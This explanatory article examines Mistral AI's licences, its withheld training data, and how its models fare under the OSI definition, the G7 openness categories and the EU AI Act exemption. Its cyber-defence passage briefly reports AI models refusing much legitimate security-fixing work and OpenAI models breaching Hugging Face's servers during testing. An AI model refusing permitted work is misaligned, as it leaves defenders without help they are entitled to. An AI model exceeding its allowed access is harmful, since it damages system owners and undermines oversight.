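# Mistral AI and the Debate over What Counts as Open-Source AI

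## What Mistral releases and what it calls open source

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. By September 2026 investors valued it at €21 billion, more than any other European AI company. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their leading models only over the internet. For most of its history, Mistral has called its downloadable models open source.

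Others dispute the label because Mistral publishes the finished models but withholds the training data and training code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than this in its Open Source AI Definition, issued in October 2024. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties but sets its own conditions for the exemption. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for an index of AI openness on the day Mistral released Large 3, accused the company of "open-washing", or presenting a product as open when important parts of it are closed.

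### The parts of a model

A developer builds a language model in steps and can publish or withhold the product of each. It first collects text as training data. Training code then feeds the text to a network of adjustable numbers, changing them slightly to improve the network's predictions of the next piece of text. The final numbers are the model weights. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, has about seven billion of them, and its largest, Large 4, has a trillion. Inference code uses the weights to answer prompts. Documentation describes how the developer did all this. The European Open Source AI Index, the database for which Liesenfeld wrote, divides these products further, with separate entries for the model card (a standard summary of design, training and testing), the datasheet describing the data, the packaged software and the API (the interface through which outside programs send prompts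 to a model on someone else's servers).

With the weights and inference code, which Mistral supplies as a Python package, a company can run the model on its own hardware, behind its own firewall, and give it sensitive data that no outside party sees. This is the main attraction that *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) describes. The company can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own examples, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. According to *Model weights*, a page of Mistral's documentation, Mistral 7B needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming card can provide, and Mixtral 8x22B needs 300. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), and a compressed version needs four, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter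 Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The weights contain no plain record of the data used to train them. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and list the books, websites or private messages behind them. A user who wants to know whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, which would inflate the score, can only probe the model indirectly. The user also cannot remove bad data and train the model again, or repeat the training to check the developer's account of it.

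Open source fits software more easily than it fits a trained model. An open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, study, modify and share a work for any purpose. With ordinary software, the source code makes all four possible, because a programmer can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A model has no single equivalent. People who adapt models do work on the weights, which is a reason to treat the weights as the source. But the weights are also the output of training, and they are as hard to read as the compiled file a software company ships when it keeps its source code private. The licences don't settle the question, since neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT obliges an owner to publish anything beyond what it chooses to license. Mistral can therefore release weights under Apache 2.0 without releasing the training data.

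### The licences

Mistral has used at least five licences for downloadable weights, and has kept other models closed.

| Terms | Main models | What the terms allow |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Mistral 7B (September 2023), Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024), Large 3 (December 2025), Small 4 (March 2026) | Any use, including commercial use and resale, if the user passes on the licence and notices |
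| No public weights | First Mistral Large (February 2024), Medium 3 (May 2025) | Access through Mistral's API; for Medium 3, also private installation for business customers |
| Non-Production License | Codestral (May 2024) | Non-commercial use and research |
| Research License | Large 2 (July 2024), Ministral 8B (October 2024), Pixtral Large (November 2024) | Non-commercial research only |
| Modified MIT | Devstral 2 (December 2025), Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | For Devstral 2: any use, except by companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
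| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Large 4 (October 2026) | Any use, except that companies selling hosted access need a separate licence for commercial use |

Mistral began restricting some models for financial reasons. In May 2024 Mistral (2024) explained its Non-Production License by saying that partners were building "high-margin products" on its models and that their success "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". In the same post it promised to keep publishing other models under Apache 2.0, and it has done so.

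Mistral introduced the Research License two months later with Large 2. The license limits use of the model, its derivatives and the text it generates to "Research Purposes", which must be "not directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". It is unusual in restricting generated text, especially since Mistral disclaims ownership of the outputs.

Mistral has not moved steadily away from open licences, since it returned to Apache 2.0 for its largest model with Large 3 in December 2025. That same month it released Devstral 2, a coding model, on narrower terms. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) repeats the standard MIT grant, with "the weights of this model" in place of the software, and allows people to deal in the model "without restriction". Clause 2 then withdraws every right from a user whose company's "global consolidated monthly revenue" exceeds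 $20 million. This restriction also covers derivatives, including those made by third parties. A larger company may ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral grants "at its sole discretion", or pay for Mistral's hosted version.

ConductAtlas' *Modified MIT License for Open Weights* records that Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, also carries a "Modified MIT" licence. The name does not show what exception the licence makes. Large 4's licence is also adapted from the MIT text, but its exception is unrelated to revenue.

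Mistral at first announced only "a custom Mistral license" for Large 4, as Franzen (2026) put it in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. It released the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License with the weights on 29 October 2026. According to Cornelißen, the licence's second paragraph requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, to get a separate licence for any commercial use of Large 4. Such a business gives third parties access through an API or hosted endpoint and lets them largely control the inputs, the settings or the training data. The definition excludes products with the model built firmly into particular functions, as well as services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs.

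Three example users are a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes on its own servers, a start-up that sells a note-taking app, and a cloud host that sells API access to models.

All three can go ahead without asking Mistral under Apache 2.0, but none of them can under the Research License. Summarising notes for patient care isn't research, even in a non-profit hospital, although a hospital team running an academic study might qualify. The licence also prohibits a start-up's proof of concept if the aim is revenue, and hosting whether or not the host charges.

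Under Devstral 2's licence, what the same three may do depends on their size. The $20 million monthly threshold is about $240 million a year, which a large university hospital exceeds and a rural clinic does not. A public hospital might argue that it is not a "company", a word the licence does not define. The start-up may use the model while it stays below the threshold, but if it fine-tunes the model and installs it on a large bank's own servers, the bank has no right to run it. A small hosting company may sell access to the model, but Amazon and Microsoft may not.

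Large 4's licence instead treats them according to the business they are in. The hospital may run the model whatever its revenue, but the cloud host needs Mistral's permission even if it is small. The start-up probably doesn't need permission if its app uses Large 4 only for set tasks such as summarising a visit, but the more freely customers can write their own prompts, the closer the app comes to hosting. The test is whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", and Cornelißen notes that the licence does not define where that begins. A big hospital excluded by Devstral 2's terms can therefore use Large 4 for free, while a small host that could offer Devstral 2 must negotiate with Mistral to offer the newer model.

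### What Mistral keeps back

Mistral does not release training data under any licence in the table. Mistral states on its help site, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford University research centre's work on what AI developers disclose, quotes this line and the explanation that follows it, which is that Mistral keeps "the training logic for models and the datasets used in training" proprietary for both its commercial models and what it calls its "Open-Source models". For Medium 3, the Stanford researchers found no public figure for the amount of training data, no breakdown by language or subject, and no description of how Mistral filtered it.

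The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry shows the same gap for a model under Apache 2.0 as for the closed Medium 3. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but there is no information on the data for either the initial training or the fine-tuning. Mistral has been slightly more forthcoming about Large 4, saying that it used 3,800 processors and that the data spanned more than 160 languages. Its later claim of "clear lineage from inception to release" concerns who trained the model and where, not the training data.

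Mensch defended the arrangement to Fortune in March 2025, saying "It's as open as you can be" (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). He said Mistral shares the weights, the inference code and many of its findings, but keeps some trade secrets because they are part of what it offers paying customers. His claim is false if taken literally, since a few developers, such as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also publish their data and training code. It is more defensible as a claim about what a company can give away while it sells its skill at training models. Goldman adds that almost none of Mistral's open-weight competitors publish their datasets either.

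### From "open source" to "open-weight"

In 2023, all the weights Mistral had published carried the Apache 2.0 licence, so "open source" was accurate at least about the licence. The company kept using the term after this was no longer true. In October 2025 its documentation still began "We open-source both pre-trained models and instruction-tuned models", above a list that included Codestral and Large 2, which businesses could not use commercially without a separate licence. Here "open-source" can only mean that people may download the weights. Two months later Mistral was still offering customers "the transparency and control of open-source models" with the model family that included Large 3.

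By October 2026, Mistral usually called its models "open-weight". Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a French site that checks AI companies' promises, counted the term six times in the announcement of the Large 4 preview and noted that Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and licence as "Coming soon". In that announcement, Mistral used "open-source models" only for competitors' models. When it released the weights, it headed the news "now open weight". Mistral also uses a looser term, "open models", which it also applies to other companies' models on its platform, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

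Mistral still sometimes uses the older term, "open source", mostly in speech. The web address of the October release ends in "oss", short for open-source software. In a statement that Dotson quotes, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the model "ML4 OSS" in one sentence and "the open-weight version" in the next. Mensch still prefers "open source" when he argues for the policy. Mistral has not explained the shift, but "open-weight" describes Large 4 better because its licence does not let everyone use it for every purpose.

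### Why Mistral publishes weights

The company's reasons for openness have also changed. In the 2024 post that introduced the Non-Production License, it called openness "a safeguard for the transparency and accountability" that AI needs. Of its stated reasons, its own practice serves this one worst, because outsiders can test a downloaded model thoroughly and still learn little about its data. In 2025 Mensch gave Goldman a more practical reason. He said scientists want to contribute to their community, so open releases help attract them to a company that can't match the salaries of its American competitors.

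In June 2026, Mensch promised in a series of social media posts to release a new open-weight model that summer, with early access in July, according to *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 17 June 2026). If he meant Large 4, it came late. The public preview opened on 6 October, and the weights followed on 29 October.

Most of what Mistral has said since then concerns dependence on suppliers. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, Mensch warned that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over the businesses that use them, and that some labs "have a track record of going after their most successful customers". The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* found the charge partly sound. Anthropic did cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025 while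 building a competing product, but Mensch offered no evidence that labs use customers' information to choose their targets. The article also pointed out that Mistral sells the remedy he proposes, open models that companies train further on their own data.

The argument had gained some force in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask Mistral for continuity above all. Stock's answer is that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". Mensch adds the political argument that open source keeps the best AI from ending up "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

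Stock and the company also point to cyber defence. Closed models often refuse to reproduce a security flaw, even for people trying to fix it. After OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from Z.ai. Models that refuse less also help attackers. Cornelißen reports that Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier. Mistral plans to tighten the safeguards, but it can't force that update on anyone who already has the weights.

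None of these later arguments depends on access to the training data. A bank that fears losing access to a model, or a security team that keeps getting refusals, needs the weights and the right to run them. To run Large 4, it also needs at least four data-centre processors. An organisation that owns or rents that hardware has the independence Stock describes, but one that would rather buy access from a cloud host depends on Mistral having licensed that host.

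## The Open Source AI Definition and why Mixtral failed it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained its Open Source Definition for software since 1998 and approves licences that meet it, including Apache 2.0 and MIT. According to FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026), the open-source community considers the OSI the "ultimate arbiter" of what is open source. The OSI can't stop a company from using the term, so its influence depends on developers and lawmakers accepting its judgement.

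Under the Open Source Definition, a program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. In 2022 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began asking what that form is for a trained model. The OSI says it first planned to finish in 2025, but its board set a deadline of October 2024 after partners warned that EU regulators might write their own definition before then. The board also wanted real examples of systems that met the definition, so at least some existing models had to qualify.

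Early in 2024, more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries worked in four groups, each of which studied one system and voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. Training code and model weights came out as "required", the code for preparing data as "likely required", and training datasets as only "maybe required". OSI staff made the components rated above "maybe" mandatory, so datasets were not. They concede that this cutoff was arbitrary, and say they wanted to test whether a definition without mandatory datasets would let in clearly closed systems such as Meta's Llama. Critics objected to the voting and to the choice of volunteers, who included two Meta employees in the group studying Llama 2. The OSI published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024.

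### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's definition begins with four freedoms: to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. To exercise these freedoms, people need the "preferred form to make modifications", which for machine learning has three elements.

The first element is data information, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where all the data came from, what it contains, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The second element is the complete source code for preparing the data and for training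 and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence. The third is the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms. The OSI wrote "terms" rather than "licence" because it is not yet clear whether copyright covers weights, or what legal instrument would make them open.

Under the definition, a developer who calls only a model's weights "Open Source" must still provide the data information and code used to produce them.

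The OSI does not always require the data itself, mainly because developers often can't lawfully share it. In its Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it divides training data into four classes:

| Class | Example or explanation | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that others can inspect while they stay online | Say in full where to find it |
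| Obtainable | Data that others can get, perhaps for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | Patient records and other personal data | Describe it in detail |

A hospital could use a detailed description of another hospital's records to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Copyright also limits the sharing of web text. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains that EU law allows developers to train on some copyrighted material but not to redistribute it.

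The answers are stricter than the definition on one point. They state that open data "must be shared", while the definition requires only a description and the two lists. A developer that fully described a freely shareable dataset but kept its copy private would meet the definition's wording but not the OSI's explanation of it.

### Mixtral 8x7B against the three elements

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them to process each token. It meets the definition's requirement for parameters because Mistral published the weights under Apache 2.0. The definition mentions intermediate weights saved during training only as an example of what a developer might add.

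Mixtral meets part of the code requirement. Mistral published the architecture and the code for running the model, but not the code used to train it or to collect and filter its data.

Mixtral falls furthest short of the requirement for data information. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mixtral of experts*, says only that the company trained the model on "data extracted from the open Web". When the technical paper followed in January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it contained nothing about the training data. A skilled person who wanted to build an equivalent model would not know which sites Mistral used, how much text it took from each or what it discarded.

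People therefore have two of the four freedoms in full, since they may use and share Mixtral as they like. They can study and modify it only in part, by examining and fine-tuning the finished weights.

### How the volunteers reached their verdict

The OSI tested its drafts on real systems, mostly in May 2024. Mer Joyce, whose firm Do Big Good ran the process, described the work in *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (Joyce, 2024). Volunteers filled in a public spreadsheet of eleven required components. For each component, they looked for the licence or other legal document that covered it, then judged whether that document allowed people to use, study, modify and share it.

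Three people reviewed Mistral's model: Mark Collier of the OpenInfra Foundation, Jean-Pierre Lorré of the French software company LINAGORA, and Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford. Nobody from Mistral took part. Reviewers of several systems had trouble finding the documents they needed, and most could not finish.

The OSI relied on outside research to settle Mixtral's result. A participant pointed Joyce to the Opening up ChatGPT project's public list of how open various language models were. She then announced that the OSI was "now categorizing" Mixtral 8x7B as not in alignment with the definition, because Mistral had not released its data pre-processing code under an OSI-approved licence. Andreas Liesenfeld, one of the researchers behind the project, accused Mistral of open-washing the following year, so his criticism and the OSI's result are not fully independent.

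The stated reason was correct but incomplete. Mistral had withheld the pre-processing code, which turns raw text into training data, but it had also withheld the training code and almost all information about the data.

Joyce's word "now" suggests a change of category, but her post gives no earlier rating. The clearest sign of a more favourable view is an unsigned text on downes.ca, written while the Open Source Initiative's eighth draft (version 0.0.8) was current, which names Mixtral among the few model families that would qualify. Its only evidence is the Apache licence on the weights and the existence of a technical paper. The eighth draft already called for training code and data information. It was looser than the final version 1.0 because it listed the contents of the data description as examples, not requirements, but Mixtral fell short of both versions.

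The OSI published these results for Mixtral and the other systems:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different licences or legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

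Mistral released Mixtral under a free licence but disclosed very little about how it built the model. BLOOM has the opposite problem, since its developers disclosed a great deal but attached a licence that restricts its use.

The Open Source Initiative calls the results "a learning moment" and says they "are not certifications of any kind". The evidence behind them is uneven. LLM360 certified its own models, a single volunteer reviewed T5, and the reviewers used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 rather than the final text. The OSI has said it will assess only legal documents and leave individual AI systems to others, as it does with software. It has therefore issued no verdict on Large 3 or any other later Mistral model.

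### What Mistral would have to publish

Mistral could bring Mixtral into line with version 1.0 without changing the licence on the weights. It would have to release, under an approved licence, the code it used to process and filter the data and to train and test the model, including the settings. It would also have to publish the full description of the data, with the lists of public and purchasable sources. On the OSI's stricter reading, it would have to share whatever data it is free to share. It could withhold private or legally unshareable material if it described that material in detail.

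Large 3 and Small 4, which are also licensed under Apache 2.0, need the same additions. Large 4 and Devstral 2 need those additions and a new licence, because some users must ask Mistral's permission and the first of the four freedoms is to use a system without having to ask.

These additions would reveal information about the training methods and datasets that Mistral describes as proprietary. A list of sources would help competitors copy its work and could also help copyright holders find their own material in the datasets.

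According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 3 June 2024, Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, closed a forum discussion about derivative models by stating that "Derivatives of non-Open Source AI cannot be Open Source AI". By that rule, a start-up could publish every detail of how it adapted Mixtral and still not meet the definition. Tarek Ziadé, who had fine-tuned a small model to describe images in the Firefox browser, disagreed. He argued that a carefully documented fine-tune should count as open source even if the original model's data was not fully traceable, according to the OSI's update of 10 June 2024.

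### Should open source require the data itself?

Many open-source veterans think the OSI asked for too little. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, called the result "less than Open Source", according to The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI’s Open Source AI Definition* (2024). He considers training data to be a model's source code and thinks the OSI should simply have explained how to apply the old definition to AI. In a remark quoted on the Linux news site LWN, Tom Callaway of Amazon Web Services warned that a "loophole that makes data optional" would devalue open source everywhere else. He also argued that a description that is too vague is no substitute for the data.

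The OSI answers that training data is not source code in the ordinary sense. Programmers write and edit source code directly, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training. People who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the data. The OSI also points out that its software definition has never required users to be able to reproduce a program exactly. Finally, it argues that requiring developers to release training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed competitors could train on everything else.

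EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a public collection of text that later became unavailable after legal challenges. According to the Open Source Initiative's update of 10 June 2024, Maffulli pointed out during the debate that under the strictest proposal, Pythia might once have qualified and then lost its status. He thought even OLMo might fail, because its developers had not specified exact versions of the data. Julia Ferraioli, who had made the proposal, replied that people need to be able to replicate a system even if few can afford to, and that the OSI's alternative was unclear and subjective.

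Her complaint about clarity is harder to answer. The definition relies on a skilled person being able to build a substantially equivalent system from a description of the data. When Jason Brooks asked in the validation thread whether anyone had checked this, Maffulli replied that the validation was meant to confirm it, but conceded that the reviewers could not test it properly because they could not find the components. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 1 July 2024 summarises a later forum proposal to train one model on the full dataset and another from the data information alone, then compare them. Maffulli mentioned that students at Carnegie Mellon University were running similar experiments. The OSI released version 1.0 without reporting such a comparison, and "substantially equivalent" still has no agreed measure.

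Mixtral fails whether open-source AI requires releasing the training data or only a usable description of it, because Mistral has published neither. The dispute affects only how much more Mistral would have to release to qualify.

### Are freely licensed weights enough?

Other developers think the definition is too demanding. Meta, whose Llama licence also restricts some uses, said in The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) that there is "no single open source AI definition". A commenter in the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* called the three elements "a wishlist" of things the OSI had never required of software. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, uses a looser test. Its *Defining Open Source AI* requires only a permissively licensed model with documentation,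 and includes Llama and IBM's Granite among its examples. Mixtral would plausibly pass that test.

The best evidence for treating the weights as the source is how people use Mistral's models. Intel built its Neural 7B chat model by fine-tuning Mistral 7B without access to Mistral's data or training code.

The OSI cites the habits of practitioners to argue that it need not require training data, but many of those practitioners don't use the original training code either, and the OSI does require that. It says it requires the code so that people can fork a system, meaning take it in a new direction with the same knowledge its creators had. It adds that software developers can rely on standard compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run, but that no standard training code exists. Forking in this sense means training again, and the data is useful for that too. The exception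 for data therefore makes more sense as a concession to privacy and copyright law than as a conclusion about what source code is.

Some critics prefer a different term for models like Mixtral. *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025), from the British open-technology group OpenUK, describes a rival standard that protects the freedoms to use and share a model but not necessarily to study or modify it. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, now avoids the term "open source AI" where she can. She said in FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) that each component should have its own standard because software, data and weights raise different legal questions.

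The OSI long resisted grading openness on a scale. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Maffulli argued that recognising degrees of openness plays "into the hands of the open washers", since every company could then claim to be open to some degree. In 2025 he still called open source a pass-or-fail threshold. Perens told FOSS Force that the threshold had not worked, because most AI companies did not accept the OSI's authority and open-washing had continued.

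### What has changed since 2024

The OSI moved towards its critics in 2026, though not by rewriting the definition. Maffulli had left in October 2025, and Duane O'Brien became executive director the following April. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for open AI, which OSI staff had helped draft over three months. The G7 (2026) text is not binding. It states that the openness of an AI "is not binary" and sets out four categories:

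| G7 term | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, all code and all training data, under an open-source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with data information in place of any data that is legally or technically impossible to share |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use |

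The G7 rule on data is stricter than the wording of version 1.0, because developers may withhold only data they can't share. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged the difference and said it had drawn on feedback about its own definition.

Mixtral and Large 3 would be "Open Weights AI" in this scheme. Large 4, which Mistral calls "open-weight", would be only "Weights Available AI" because of its restriction on hosting companies.

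In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk applied the categories to 40 prominent models with downloadable weights. It put half under "Open Weights", half under "Weights Available", and none in either open-source category. The data and code for OLMo and Pythia are public, but RedMonk left both models out as uncompetitive. It concluded that the G7 had in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights" as the practical term, and welcomed this as a way to protect the older meaning of open source.

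The OSI still uses its own term. In September 2026 it published the post *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The following month it held the first of a series of meetings on the future of the definition, which it describes in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). A session at the All Things Open conference a year earlier had promised recommendations for an updated version, but on 1 December 2026 the OSI's website still listed version 1.0.

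## Whether Mistral's models qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act is law, unlike the OSI's definition and the G7's vocabulary. Its open-source exemption sets conditions on the licence and the public availability of the weights, but not on the training data. Mixtral can therefore meet them even though it failed the OSI's test, while Large 4 probably can't.

### How open models got an exemption

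The European Commission's original 2021 proposal mostly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the developers of the underlying models. Mistral objected. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not models, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister advising Mistral, made a similar case. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

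They did not get this. The compromise of December 2023 imposed some duties on providers of every general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) and more on providers of the most powerful ones. Open-source models received a partial exemption.

On 26 February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI* describes as a way to offer Mistral's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft also invested €15 million. Some legislators felt deceived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions had been a front for American technology companies. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would protect a European alternative, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying. The partnership's main product,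 the first Mistral Large, had no public weights, so the open-source exemption could not cover it.

### What the exemption lifts

The exemption is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which duties it removes:

| Duty | Does the exemption lift it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request | Yes |
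| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products | Yes |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | No |

Exempt models must still have a training data summary and a copyright policy because, as the Commission notes, a developer can release a model under an open-source licence and still reveal little about its training data or how it complied with copyright law. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and obey notices from copyright owners who opt out of data mining.

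The training-content summary is much less detailed than the data information that the OSI requires, because the Commission's template requires only the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content. Mistral used to say that it did not communicate on its training datasets at all, but it now publishes these summaries. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an evaluation by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, records that Mistral last updated the summary for that small model on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

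The exemption saves Mistral very little work. It waives the requirement to appoint an authorised representative, which never applied to Mistral because it is a French company. It also waives two sets of documentation, but Mistral has to prepare both for its closed models anyway. A small American developer with one open model would gain more. Business customers also want to know what they are building on, whether or not the law entitles them to that information. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, offers documentation for that model as a download, although the model's Apache 2.0 licence is the kind that could excuse Mistral from providing it.

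### What a model must do to qualify

The Act requires a "free and open-source licence" but does not define the term in detail. The Commission's guidelines list four rights, all of which a licence must grant to qualify.

Access means that anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety or security, but not in a way that discriminates unfairly, for example by country of origin. Use means that the provider will not charge for using the model or restrict it through intellectual property rights, except to require credit or sharing on the same or comparable terms. Modification means that anyone may alter the model. Distribution means that people may pass on the original or their own version. They may sell their version under a closed licence unless the original licence requires them to keep the same terms.

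The Commission lists four restrictions that disqualify a licence: limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbidding redistribution, requiring extra permission above a certain number of users, and requiring "separate commercial licences for specific use cases". It allows some restrictions on dangerous uses, provided they are proportionate to a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights and do not unfairly single out particular groups of users.

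A provider also can't make money from access to the model. It can't charge for commercial use while letting academics use the model for free, or charge only users above a certain scale. It can't require people to buy support before they get the model, or offer the model only on its own website in exchange for payment or exposure to advertisements. Demanding users' personal data also counts as making money from access, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security.

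Mistral may sell optional services, such as hosted access to the same model, technical support, or a premium version with extra features, as long as people don't have to pay to obtain, use, change or share the model itself. A company that downloads Large 3 and runs it on its own machines pays Mistral nothing. If the exemption ruled out such services, it would be useless to almost any business that publishes weights, since most of them earn their money this way.

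Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a product. The Commission does not require the provider to publish the training data or code.

### Mistral's licences under the guidelines

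The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, however, while judging each case individually. On that reading, Mistral's licences fare as follows:

| Terms | Example | Does the licence qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Mixtral 8x7B, Large 3 | Yes | Anyone may use, change and share the model |
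| Non-Production License | Codestral | No | Excludes commercial use |
| Research License | Large 2 | No | Excludes everything but non-commercial research |
| Modified MIT with revenue cap | Devstral 2 | Apparently not | Larger companies need a commercial licence |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Large 4 | Apparently not | Companies that sell hosted access need a separate licence |
| No public weights | Medium 3 | No | Nobody can download the model freely |

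Devstral 2 is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, although Mistral could argue that its threshold is based on revenue, while the Commission's example of a forbidden threshold is based on the number of users. The Commission separately treats free use up to "a certain scale", with payment beyond it, as a way of making money from the model. Mistral's clause also removes a large company's rights to use, modify and share the weights. Yet Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), the announcement of Devstral 2, describes the model as "open-source and permissively licensed".

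Large 4 is a closer case, because Mistral could say that it has only reserved one line of business for itself. But selling access to a model is a use of it, so making cloud hosts ask Mistral first looks like requiring a separate commercial licence for a specific use case. The allowance for safety restrictions doesn't help, because the clause depends on who sells access, not on whether the access is dangerous. Chinese competitors have the same difficulty. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot requires a separate agreement for its Kimi K3 model once a corporate group's revenue passes $20 million, and requires very large products to display the model's name.

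### Why a powerful model loses the exemption anyway

A model with "systemic risk" does not qualify for the exemption, whatever its licence. The Act defines these as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause widespread harm if they fail or are misused. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to open-source models.

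The exemption rests on the idea that public weights already provide transparency, but transparency does not make a model safe.

The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. For a standard language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model trains on). The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the weights during training.

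The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters each time. Since the Commission's more general method counts the operations actually performed, it makes sense to use the 49 billion active parameters for P. The threshold is then:

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

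Cornelißen also counts the input and output layers, which raises the active parameters to 52 billion and lowers the figure to about 32 trillion tokens. Mistral hasn't said how many tokens it used, but 34 trillion would not be unusual, since two of the small models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion.

That estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Mistral trained Large 4 this way for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. The Commission counts this training towards the total because it treats all of a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the operations used to generate discarded examples count too.

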